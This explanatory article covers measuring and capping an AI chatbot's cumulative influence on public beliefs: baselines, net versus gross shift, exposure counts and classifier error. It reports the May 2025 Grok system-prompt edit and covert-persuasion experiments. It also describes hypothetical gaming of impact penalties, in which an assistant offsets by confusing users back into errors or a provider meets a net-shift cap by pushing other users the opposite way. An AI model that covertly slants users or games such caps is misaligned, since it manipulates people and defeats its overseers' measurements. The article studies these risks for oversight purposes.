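# Measuring and Capping an AI System's Cumulative Influence on a Population's Beliefs

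## Why influence is counted across a population

An AI system's cumulative influence is the total difference it makes to a population's beliefs over a period, compared with what would have happened under a stated baseline, such as the same population having no AI system. The idea applies to anything that gives people information, including the AI summaries at the top of search results, but most of the research concerns chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which answer questions in ordinary language. Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by processing huge amounts of it. The provider is the company that runs the chatbot and can change its instructions or training.

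In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Gausen defines influence as an AI system convincing someone to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. Counting influence across a population means making that comparison for each person, including those the system never reached, and adding up the differences.

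### One conversation and the total

Reviewers of AI behaviour usually check whether a single reply or conversation is accurate, fair and free of manipulation. Assessing the combined influence of many conversations can lead to a different verdict. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat named Taylor who asked Claude for strategic voting options in the Los Angeles mayoral primary to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two. Claude linked to voter guides, described the races, and recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman.

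This conversation is hard to fault on its own. Taylor had said what she wanted and asked for advice, and a politically minded friend might have given her the same answer. But a friend advises only a handful of people. If Claude makes the same recommendation to most left-leaning voters who ask something similar, one judgement about tactics reaches all of them. Whether that is a problem depends on how many people asked and how many followed the advice, and Taylor's transcript doesn't include either number.

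Someone reading transcripts would flag a pushy chatbot and pass one that tilts slightly but consistently toward one side of a disputed question, yet the slanted chatbot can shift the population's average opinion more. That shift is roughly the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect on each. A pushy chatbot that moves one person in 10,000 by half a unit on an opinion scale shifts the average by 0.00005 units. A slanted chatbot that reaches half the population and moves each person it reaches by a hundredth of a unit shifts the average by 0.005 units, a hundred times as much.

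Slanted advice moves a population's average belief more when everyone consults the same model than when people consult independent advisers with slants of similar size. Each adviser's pull on a client can be written as *b* + *e*, where *b* is a lean that all the advisers share and *e* is the adviser's own lean, which is equally likely to point either way and has a typical size of *s*. Averaged over *N* independent advisers, the personal leans mostly cancel, leaving *b* plus a remainder of about *s*/√*N*. For 10,000 clients with one adviser each, a typical personal lean of 0.1 units and no shared lean, the remainder is about 0.001 units. If all 10,000 clients consult one model with a lean of 0.1 units, the average moves by the full 0.1.

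Human advisers also have a *b*, since they read the same newspapers and went through the same schools, so they differ from a chatbot in degree. A chatbot also does not push everyone in the same direction if it adapts its answers to what each user already thinks. Having several competing providers does not rule out a shared push, however, because their models may lean the same way. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of "monocultures" that favour certain ways of gathering information and weighing evidence, and *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) puts the homogenization of beliefs first in its list of threats.

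### The Grok episode of May 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on his social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody at xAI changed its system prompt, the instructions that a provider places before every conversation. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduced the company's statement that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke internal policy.

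For some hours afterwards, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. Musk had promoted the claim, which the South African government strongly denies. One of these replies went to a baseball podcast that had asked for a Baltimore Orioles shortstop's statistics. Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus...* (2025) describes another exchange, about the streaming service Max going back to the name HBO. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?", and got an answer about attacks on white farmers.

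Golbeck noticed that the replies kept making nearly identical points, although chatbot output normally varies. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the answer and that a mistake made it come up far more often than intended. If she is right, the public saw the instruction malfunctioning. Had it worked properly, it would have shaped only the answers to people who asked about South Africa, and they would not have been alerted by an out-of-place reply to a question about baseball.

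xAI took nearly two days to explain itself. It then promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It had been through something similar that February, when an unapproved prompt change briefly made Grok block results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, as Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported. In July 2025 xAI had to remove another directive after Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

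These reports document strange answers but don't show whether anyone changed their mind, and the May episode may have persuaded almost nobody. Still, one person's edit changed what a chatbot said to everyone using it, within hours and across unrelated subjects. No newspaper editor or party official has quite that kind of control over private conversations.

### Three routes to a shifted population

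People usually think of an AI system's influence as deliberate persuasion by its provider. The provider can write a slant into the system prompt or train it into the model, which leaves no text for an outsider to find. The Grok case shows that one employee with the right access may be able to do this.

An AI system can slant people's beliefs without anyone intending it to. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, deliberately left intent out of their definition of AI persuasion. One of their examples is LaMDA, a Google language model that convinced the engineer Blake Lemoine in 2022 that it was sentient, which Google had never meant it to do. Slant can also enter through the material a system looks up. According to an article in Lawfare, answers depend on which sources an AI system retrieves, and on which are reachable and current enough to use. If a newspaper blocks automated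 readers, its views are left out even though nobody decided to exclude them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* studies another route, in which language models polish people's posts before publication and the slant reaches readers in other people's words.

Outsiders can also plant sources for chatbots to find and cite, as some already do around elections. The provider may be as much a victim of this as the user.

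A measurement of total influence doesn't need to separate these routes, because it counts changes in belief whatever their cause. But the remedies differ considerably. Restricting who may edit a system prompt doesn't stop anyone from planting a website, and a provider with excellent intentions can still run a slanted model.

### How many people are exposed

OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026), and by December it put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion. That number probably overstates how many people use it, because OpenAI acknowledges in its own research that people with several accounts or devices are double counted (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, 2026).

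Surveys avoid that problem. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. ChatGPT had reached 44% of adults, up from 34% a year earlier.

News and politics are a much smaller part of this. In the same survey, 13% of adults said they get news from chatbots. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) put weekly use for news at 10% worldwide, up from 7% in 2025, and found that only 1% of people called AI their main news source. Those figures come from an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Estimates of political use depend heavily on the question asked. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 US adults, about 56% said they never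 use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so a large minority may do so at least occasionally. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reported that 15% of 1,892 registered voters polled in May expected to seek political information from a chatbot in the autumn.

Six in ten US adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries in search results, so AI-written text likely reaches many people who would never consult a chatbot about politics. The Reuters Institute found that a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge how reliable a news source is. A slant in those judgments could affect which other sources these people believe.

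### Scales, standard deviations and fair comparisons

Researchers usually measure a belief by asking people how far they agree with a statement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Different questions and scales give different raw numbers, so researchers convert shifts into standard deviations (SD). One SD is the usual spread of answers around their average. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reported shifts in attitudes to a universal basic income in both units, and its figures imply that one SD was about 1.4 points on a five-point scale. A shift of 0.01 SD is then 0.014 points, the same average change as if 14 people in every 1,000 had moved one step along the scale and the rest had stayed put. Among 100 million people, that is 1.4 million such steps.

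It is also hard to know what caused a shift in beliefs. Comparing chatbot users with non-users doesn't show this, because the two groups already differed. The Reuters Institute found that 17% of the youngest age group used chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest, and that use was higher at both political extremes. A gap in opinions between users and non-users could reflect any of these differences. The standard solution is to randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot. The groups are then alike on average in every respect except the assignment, so any later difference between them beyond what chance would produce was caused by the chatbot.

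People randomly assigned to a chatbot may never discuss the topic being studied with it. Suppose 1,000 people receive a chatbot that favors one side on tax policy. The bias appears in conversations with 600 of them, whose views shift by 0.05 SD on average, while the other 400 people's views do not change. The average shift across all 1,000 is 0.03 SD. This is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a system, including people who never encountered the persuasive content. It understates how persuasive an argument is to those who encounter it, but it is more useful for measuring a chatbot's effect on a population, because a real population also includes many people who never raise the subject.

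Detecting small effects takes many participants. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of *d* standard deviations (SD) at the conventional 5% significance level, a simple two-group experiment needs about 16/*d*² people in each group. That is 400 people per group for an effect of 0.2 SD and about 160,000 for 0.01 SD. Asking people the same question beforehand and adjusting for their answers can cut the number several-fold, but detecting the smaller effect would still take tens of thousands. A slant can therefore matter across a country but be too small for an ordinary experiment to detect, let alone for a user to notice.

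### Who raised the concern, and who doubts it

Burtell and Woodside warned in 2023 that persuasion ordinarily spreads from person to person, but a system that persuades millions directly could change mass opinion in a short time. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, shifted the focus from deliberate campaigns to hidden influence. It argues that this influence enters while companies are developing AI systems, that social dynamics then amplify it, and that early intervention may still reverse the results.

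*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) widens the case further with three mechanisms: persuasion and manipulation; cognitive offloading, in which people hand their thinking over to AI; and feedback loops, in which people and AI systems draw on each other's output until the range of ideas narrows. Its thirty authors, who include Gausen and two people who also wrote the 2025 paper, say the loops are already making ideas more alike. They also think AI could greatly improve how people reason, though not by default.

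Velez and colleagues think many people overestimate the danger, at least from covert persuasion. They point out that nearly all the alarming results come from experiments that pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and that such conversations are rare in ordinary use. Their own eight-week field experiment, with a chatbot that argued covertly, produced an intention-to-treat effect of 0.034 SD, or about one person in twenty moving one step on a five-point scale. They call this effect modest, which it plainly is for any one user, but concede that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

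## Defining the quantity and choosing a baseline

Influence on beliefs can be measured only after specifying which beliefs, whose, over what period, and compared with what. The 0.034 SD effect that Velez and colleagues call modest is based on answers to three survey questions about a universal basic income. The respondents were registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota who had agreed to use a custom-built chatbot, and they answered after eight weeks. The comparison group had used the same chatbot without its hidden instruction to argue. Changing any of these choices would change the number, even if the chatbot's replies stayed the same word for word.

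### Which beliefs, whose, and for how long

Velez and colleagues also treated one of their questions as an imaginary ballot, counting support as a vote in favour and every other answer as a vote against. On that measure, the covert arguments shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. A yes-or-no measure is easy to explain to a legislator, but it is poor at detecting small effects because it ignores everyone whose views moved without changing their vote.

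*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) defines one measure of each sort. Its 304 participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate their belief in a statement before and after reading an AI response. Subtracting 50 from each rating gives a score *x*, whose sign shows the person's stance and whose size shows the strength of the belief. A belief switch occurs when the scores before and after have opposite signs. A belief shift is *a* × (*x* after − *x* before), where *a* is +1 if the AI response supports the statement and −1 if it opposes it. Someone who drops from 90 to 60 after reading an opposing response has shifted by 30 points but has not switched.

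An assistant can also make people less sure of their opinions without changing those opinions. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports on conversations in which an AI tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's stated views. The conversations reduced confidence, for up to 21 days, and never raised it. Things other than beliefs might also change. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) distinguish a person's beliefs about the world from their preferences, which they divide into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They also point out that asking people what they prefer helps to form the preference, so a measurer should ask the comparison group the same questions equally often.

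Averaging over more beliefs can hide a large shift in one of them. If an assistant shifts opinion on one question by 0.1 SD and leaves 999 others alone, the average shift over all 1,000 is 0.0001 SD, which looks negligible. Reporting the largest shift alongside the average addresses this, but the largest of 1,000 noisy estimates will be sizeable by chance alone.

The choice of people matters at least as much. Suppose 40 million of a country's 100 million adults use one assistant, and the provider updates it so that it tilts in favour of the government paying everyone a basic income. Over eight weeks, the tilt moves users by an average of 0.034 SD compared with the same assistant before the update. The direct shift in the population, which leaves out whatever users pass on to the other 60 million adults, is 0.4 × 0.034 = 0.0136 SD. This is equivalent to 1.9 million people each moving one step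 on a five-point scale. A critic could quote the larger effect on users who actually encountered the argument for a basic income and a provider could quote 0.0136 SD, and both would be accurate because the figures describe different groups.

The period matters because influence can wear off. If a slant moves users by 0.1 SD in January and the effect halves every month, only about 0.003 SD is left by June. A survey in June would find almost no effect, even though the slant could have affected a referendum held in January. So the measurer has to name the date on which beliefs are compared, or average over several dates, and ideally choose dates on which people decide something.

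### Net shift, gross shift and spread

For each person *i*, write *Y*ᵢ(AI) for the belief that person holds at the end of the period with the assistant, and *Y*ᵢ(base) for the belief they would have held under the baseline, both in SD. The assistant's effect on that person is the difference:

*d*ᵢ = *Y*ᵢ(AI) − *Y*ᵢ(base)

Three summaries of these differences are useful for a population of *n* people:

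Net shift = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

Gross shift = (|*d*₁| + |*d*₂| + … + |*d*ₙ|) / *n*

Change in spread = SD of *Y*(AI) − SD of *Y*(base)

Suppose the assistant moves half of its 40 million users by +0.3 SD and the other half by −0.3 SD. The net shift is zero, but the gross shift is 0.3 SD among users and 0.12 SD across all adults. Polls taken before and after would show no change in average opinion on basic income, although 40 million people had changed their views by an amount that would be large for almost any political campaign.

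The change in spread depends on which users moved in which direction. If users' beliefs start as a bell curve with an SD of 1, movements unrelated to prior beliefs raise the SD to 1.04. If everyone above the average moves up and everyone below it moves down, the SD rises to 1.25. If people move toward the middle instead, it falls to 0.78. Net and gross shift are identical in all three cases, so they can't distinguish a population that is polarizing from one that is converging.

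The distinction changes how to read the 0.034 SD. Velez and colleagues had their chatbot argue against whatever each person already thought, and counted movement toward the chatbot's side as positive. Opponents of a basic income moved 0.057 SD toward it, and supporters moved 0.022 SD away. Since the chatbot argued with 855 supporters and only 468 opponents, most of this cancels, and the net shift is roughly 0.006 SD in favour of a basic income. The 0.034 SD is better understood as a floor on the gross shift, because the average size of the movements within each group can't be smaller than the size of that group's average movement. Using it for a one-way tilt, as in the 100-million country, assumes that the assistant would be equally effective when it argues one side to everybody. That may overstate the effect, since many users would already agree.

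A worse problem with gross shift is that nobody can observe it. A randomized experiment can measure the net shift and the change in spread by comparing the two groups as wholes. But gross shift depends on what the same person would believe with the assistant and without it, and each person experiences only one of the two. Kallus (2022) proved in *What's the Harm?* that for yes-or-no outcomes, the share of people a change harms can't be determined exactly, even with unlimited experimental data, except in degenerate cases. For example, if half of users support a policy with the assistant and half support it without, the assistant may have changed nobody's position or everybody's.

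Kallus also showed how to narrow the range. If a share *p*₀ supports the policy under the baseline and *p*₁ supports it with the assistant, the share who left the supporting side can't exceed the smaller of *p*₀ and 1 − *p*₁. When both are 50%, the limit is 50%, which rules nothing out. But if the users belong to two equally large parties, one with 90% support and one with 10%, and these shares are the same with and without the assistant, the limit falls to 10% in each party. So at most 10% of all users left the supporting side and, because total support didn't change, at most 10% joined it. Other information known about people beforehand can tighten the limits in the same way.

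Average movements within known groups are a safer basis for estimating gross shift than individual changes, and they give a minimum for it. Wu and colleagues measured individual changes by asking the same people before and after. They found that 19.3% of responses moved away from the AI's stance, which an average would have hidden. Some of those participants had misread which side the AI was on, and the figure drops to 12.2% when it is calculated from the stance they thought they had read. Individual changes also include random variation in survey answers. If people's answers typically differ by 0.3 SD between two askings for no reason, the calculated gross shift is about 0.24 SD even without any AI influence.

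### Baselines from impact regularization

AI safety researchers encountered the baseline problem in their work on impact regularization, which means training or constraining a powerful AI system so that it changes the world little beyond its task. Measuring that change requires a baseline, just as measuring influence does.

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) propose giving an AI the goal *U* = *u* − *μR*, where *u* scores the task, *R* is a penalty for the difference the AI makes to the world, and *μ* sets the weight of that penalty. Their baseline is the world in which the AI was never successfully turned on. To let the AI conceive of such a world, they imagine a start signal that has a tiny chance of failing to arrive. They would describe each world by millions or even billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing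 numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of *R* is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these variables' values. For beliefs, the variables would be answers to survey questions.

In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, the voter picks Alice over Bob partly for that reason, and Alice narrowly wins. They don't want to call this high impact, because many trivial events could have swung such a close race and nobody could have predicted that this one would. That seems right for chatbots too. The total should include a consistent slant, which has a predictable average effect, however small, but not a stray remark that tips an election by chance.

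Other parts of their proposal fit chatbots badly. They suggest exempting the AI's messages from the penalty so that it can still be useful, but they warn that the messages may then be dangerous. Nearly all of a chatbot's influence comes through its messages, so the exemption would exclude the influence to be measured. They also concede that many low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. Many conversations with one chatbot can add up in the same way. Their remedy is to make each AI indifferent to the others, which they call a patch.

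*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) separates the choice of baseline from the choice of how to measure distance from it. The paper tests three baselines on simple simulated agents that move around a grid, gaining points for a task and losing points for side effects. Researchers have since applied such penalties to recommender systems. Each baseline has a counterpart in measuring beliefs.

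With the **starting state** as the baseline, the agent loses points for any departure from how things stood when it began. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person. Under two of the three distance measures, the agent took the sushi off the belt on the way to its goal, because a person eating it would have changed the world. An assistant with this baseline would try to hold public opinion where it stood on launch day. If a large trial then showed that a basic income raises or lowers employment, people would ordinarily revise their views, and the assistant could reduce its penalty by talking them out of it. Even when nobody trains on the number, it counts opinion changes caused by scandals, recessions and new studies as the assistant's influence. Before-and-after surveys use this baseline. It does little harm in an experiment like Wu and colleagues', which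 took about half an hour, but a great deal over a year.

The **inaction baseline** compares the actual world with one in which the agent did nothing from the start, so natural change no longer counts against the agent. This baseline caused a problem in a test where the agent earned points for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its points, and put the vase back to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. An assistant would do the same with beliefs if it correctly told a user what the employment trial found, got credit for a good answer, and then confused the user in later conversations until they returned to their old mistake.

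Offsetting can also work across people. Suppose the assistant has moved 20 million users by 0.034 SD toward supporting a basic income, and the provider faces a cap on net shift. The provider can bring the net shift to zero by moving its other 20 million users by 0.034 SD the opposite way. This complies with the cap but doubles the average gross shift among users, from 0.017 to 0.034 SD.

Some offsetting is welcome. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it again before the wind knocks over a vase indoors. They would let a system undo the by-products of its task but not the task's purpose, and they consider distinguishing the two an unsolved problem. A user who wants help with a debate speech in favour of a basic income may come away more convinced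 than before, and a closing note on the other side's best argument would offset that by-product. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn that reversing old changes can do severe harm, since people may have made decisions based on them. If someone left a job or joined a party because of what an assistant told them two years ago, a campaign to change their mind back would not return them to their earlier situation.

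The **stepwise inaction** baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action, with everything earlier taken as given. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes it, and has no reason to undo it afterwards. But comparing outcomes only right after the action misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the moment of comparison, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. For example, an assistant might recommend a news site that campaigns for a basic income. The conversation changes nobody's view of the policy, but the site does over the next six months. A survey taken right before and right after the conversation would miss that change.

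Krakovna and colleagues correct the baseline by projecting two futures, one with the action and one without, and comparing them throughout. That is easy in a grid world with a perfect simulator. No one has such a simulator for public opinion, but a measurer can randomly assign people to two versions of an assistant and survey both groups repeatedly for months, observing the two futures instead of predicting them.

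Doing nothing can also cause harm. Lindner and colleagues note that a car whose driver does nothing on a highway will probably crash. They also distinguish an agent that does nothing from one that nobody ever deployed, because an agent's presence alone can have effects. The same applies to an assistant that refuses political questions. Users who cancelled their newspaper subscription when they started relying on the assistant won't necessarily resubscribe when it stops answering those questions.

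### Four baselines for a chatbot

In practice, there are a few candidate baselines for a chatbot. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each one to the country of 100 million people. The figures in that column are invented, except for the 0.034, but they are consistent with one another because they all describe the same assistant giving the same answers.

| Baseline | What the comparison shows | Who would favour it | Shift among users (SD) |
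|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | The whole effect of having the assistant | Critics of AI, historians, legislators | 0.014 |
| A search engine | The effect of asking a chatbot instead of searching | Providers defending their product | 0.009 |
| The previous version | The effect of the latest update | Engineers deciding on a release | 0.034 |
| A deliberately balanced model | The effect of the assistant's slant | Auditors, campaigners, election authorities | 0.004 |

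In this invented case, the old version had been reducing users' support for a basic income by 0.020 SD compared with no AI. The update moved them back and slightly past neutral. The change is a sizeable push compared with the previous version, but looks more like a correction compared with a balanced model.

The no-AI baseline comes closest to what people mean when they worry about AI and public opinion, but it is the hardest to use. A researcher can pay volunteers to stay off chatbots for a month, but their friends, teachers and newspapers will keep using them, so the experiment measures only the effect of the volunteers' own use. Measuring against this baseline also includes influence from learning true things, which few people would want to cap.

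Providers can fairly argue for using a search engine as the baseline, because many of their users would otherwise have typed the same question into one. However, search results have their own slants, and if the AI summary above them leans the same way as the chatbot, the comparison may show no influence.

Comparing with the previous version is easy and well controlled, because the provider can randomly give some users the old model and others the new one. But this comparison can miss drift across versions. Ten updates that each move users by 0.01 SD in the same direction add up to 0.1 SD, yet no single comparison shows more than 0.01 SD. A provider could keep one old version frozen as a permanent reference, but that version would gradually fall behind the news. Ordinary learning about recent events would then begin to show up as influence, as it does with the starting-state baseline.

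Using a balanced model as the baseline isolates slant, which is what most proposals for a limit target. Velez and colleagues did this in a side test, giving some participants a chatbot that spoke well of social media and others one that gave the pros and cons. Someone still has to write the balanced model's instruction and decide what goes in it.

Campaign advertisements are another candidate for the baseline. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, and found the models more persuasive. An election regulator might like this baseline because it compares chatbots with a form of persuasion that the law already permits. However, it doesn't provide a zero point, because advertisements are also meant to persuade people.

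### Whether any baseline is neutral

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that none of these baselines can be neutral. The midpoint between left and right isn't neutral, because the moderate views found there are political positions too. Taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. No one can verify neutrality afterwards either, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden.

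Their objections apply especially to the balanced model. Presenting every reasonable view requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. The answers get long, and giving weak and strong positions equal room can mislead people about how credible each one is. Even stating a fact can favor one side. In one of their examples, a user asks what share of the budget schools should get and the model replies with the current share, which may come across as an endorsement of it. The objections also apply to the no-AI baseline, which treats the existing mixture of newspapers, broadcasters and social media as the standard from which AI departs. People who think that mixture is badly slanted have no reason to accept it as the zero point.

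Fisher and colleagues take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways of approximating it. One is to require that a model answer everyone the same way, regardless of what it knows about them. An auditor can test this without deciding who is right about basic income, but the test wouldn't catch a model that gives everyone the same slanted answer.

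The zero point is therefore a choice, but the measurement isn't arbitrary. The difference between two specified systems is a matter of fact, and people who disagree about which system is fairer can still agree on how far apart the systems leave their users. Kanwal and Tran similarly measure their influence budget against a reference policy that may vary with the context. If a limit has consequences, someone other than the provider should probably fix the baseline before the results are in. A provider free to choose afterwards could use the table above to report 0.004 SD instead of 0.034.

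## Counting how often people meet slanted content

Estimating exposure requires knowing how often a topic comes up and how often the answers on it lean to one side of the chosen baseline. A provider can get the first figure from its conversation logs. Logs are a poor source for the second, so auditors usually send a chatbot test questions and examine the replies.

Suppose the 40 million users in the invented country each have 20 conversations a week, for a total of 800 million. If 1.8% of these concern economic problems, and 10% of the answers tilt toward a basic income, users have about 1.4 million slanted conversations a week. Errors in the two percentages multiply, so if each could be wrong by a factor of two, the true figure could be from 0.36 million to 5.8 million.

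### Counting topics without reading conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and employers, so a provider shouldn't have staff read their chats to count topics. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to avoid this. Clio samples conversations, and a language model writes a short answer to a fixed question about each one, such as what the user wanted, leaving out identifying details. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar answers getting similar numbers, and uses these lists to group the answers. A model then writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a final automated check looks for private details in the descriptions. Analysts see only the descriptions and the counts.

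Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy in a test on artificial conversations whose topics were known in advance. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic let teams at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR use it to study their own questions in about 250,000 conversations each.

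Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) recommends measuring how common a topic is by asking a multiple-choice question and tallying the answers. It recommends this over grouping conversations and counting each group's members because two runs on the same data produce different groups. Grouping also gives each conversation a single topic, although about 10% of conversations cover several, so a question about basic income in the middle of a chat about a job search could go uncounted.

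Dropping small groups of conversations protects users' privacy but removes data on rare topics and small places. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from summaries of such groups, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. Eleven US states held congressional primaries in May 2026, but Anthropic's public dataset had enough political conversations to report figures for only eight of them.

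The wording of the question also matters. Anthropic removed one question's results from the Oxford study because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. Such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The outside teams tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read, but WildChat leans toward casual and creative use. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

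### How much conversation is political

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on political conversations with Claude. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations from one week, which Velez and colleagues date to September 21–27. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day, and *Elections and AI in 2024* covers the previous election cycle. An outside analysis in Free Systems' newsletter, *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, used the public dataset to cover the spring.

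| Period | Category | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before the November 2024 election | Elections, across all Anthropic products | just over 1% |
| April–May 2026 | Politics and public record, US | about 0.5% |
| September 21–27, 2026 | Elections or voting, US | 0.51% |
| September 21–27, 2026 | Politics, public policy or social issues, US | 5.75% |
| Election Day 2026 | Elections or voting, US | over 5% |
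| Election Day 2026 | Politics, broadly defined, US | about 10% |

Within a single week, the share of conversations counted as political varies more than tenfold depending on how politics is defined. Someone worried about a slant on immigration or welfare needs the broad category, while someone worried about candidate recommendations needs one much narrower than any in the table. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US conversations in September. That is roughly 25 conversations in the sample, so chance alone gives a 95% range of about 0.006% to 0.015%. The spring data roughly agree. Free Systems found that 3% of political conversations, or 0.015% of all conversations, ended in advice or a recommendation.

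Timing matters just as much. The share about elections or voting rose about tenfold between late September and Election Day. Free Systems had estimated that holding a primary raised a state's political share by about 20%, and crudely projected a national share of 0.7% for November. That monthly figure isn't directly comparable with a single day's, but monthly averages would miss the peak, which falls when people are deciding how to vote. Requests for a choice were much more common in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters know little about these contests from other sources, so a slant might matter more there than the overall share suggests.

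Google has published a report on how people use Gemini, but its categories are too coarse to show specific political uses, according to Free Systems. Anthropic's figures can't substitute for the missing data, because ChatGPT has more users than Claude and there's no good reason to assume that ChatGPT or Gemini users ask about the same things as Claude users.

The share of conversations affected is also different from the share of people affected. Suppose 1,000 users have 50 conversations each, and 0.5% of all these conversations, or 250, are political. About 222 people have at least one if the political conversations are spread randomly across users, but only 25 do if 25 enthusiasts have ten each. In the eight-week experiment, the hidden arguments appeared in about 3.4% of conversations but reached 60% of participants. A provider can find out how many people are affected by counting distinct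 accounts as well as conversations.

Surveys suggest that political use is spread across many users. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a survey of 2,499 UK adults around the 2024 general election, in which 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had sought information relevant to their vote from a chatbot. In the same year, elections made up less than 0.5% of the overall use of Anthropic's products. The countries and products differ, but a topic can easily make up a small share of conversations and still reach a third of users.

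### False positives on rare topics

Even a very good automated classifier can overcount rare topics. If 1,000 of 200,000 conversations (0.5%) are about elections, a classifier with 95% sensitivity correctly flags 95% of them, or 950. If its specificity is 99%, it correctly passes over 99% of the other 199,000 conversations but wrongly flags the remaining 1,990. It therefore flags 2,940 conversations in total. This gives a raw rate of 1.47%, almost three times the true rate, and only 32% of the flagged conversations are about elections.

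The correction is simple if the error rates are known. Let *p* be the true rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. The raw rate *r* is then:

*r* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here that is (0.0147 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.005, the true rate of 0.5%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

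The corrected estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate, *f*. If the provider believes *f* is 1% but it is really 1.5%, the estimate comes out at 1.03%, double the true value. If *f* is really 0.5%, the estimate is slightly below zero. Estimating *f* to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 carefully labelled conversations that are *not* about elections. Labels from a public collection like WildChat may not help much, because a classifier can make different mistakes on different traffic.

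Checking a random sample of the flagged conversations by a slower, more reliable method takes far fewer labels. With 1,000 checks, the provider would find that about 32% of them are really slanted, give or take three points. Since 1.47% of all conversations are flagged, the slanted ones among them make up about 0.47% of the total. The provider must then add the slanted conversations that the classifier missed, which are only 0.025% of the unflagged ones. A check of 1,000 unflagged conversations would probably find none, but even then up to 0.3% of unflagged conversations could be slanted, so estimating the missed share takes 10,000 checks or more. The careful labelling probably also requires asking some users for permission to read their chats, and those who agree may be unusual.

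Uncorrected rates distort trends as well. If the true share rises from 0.5% to 5%, the same classifier's raw rate goes from 1.47% to 5.7%, so a tenfold increase looks like a fourfold one.

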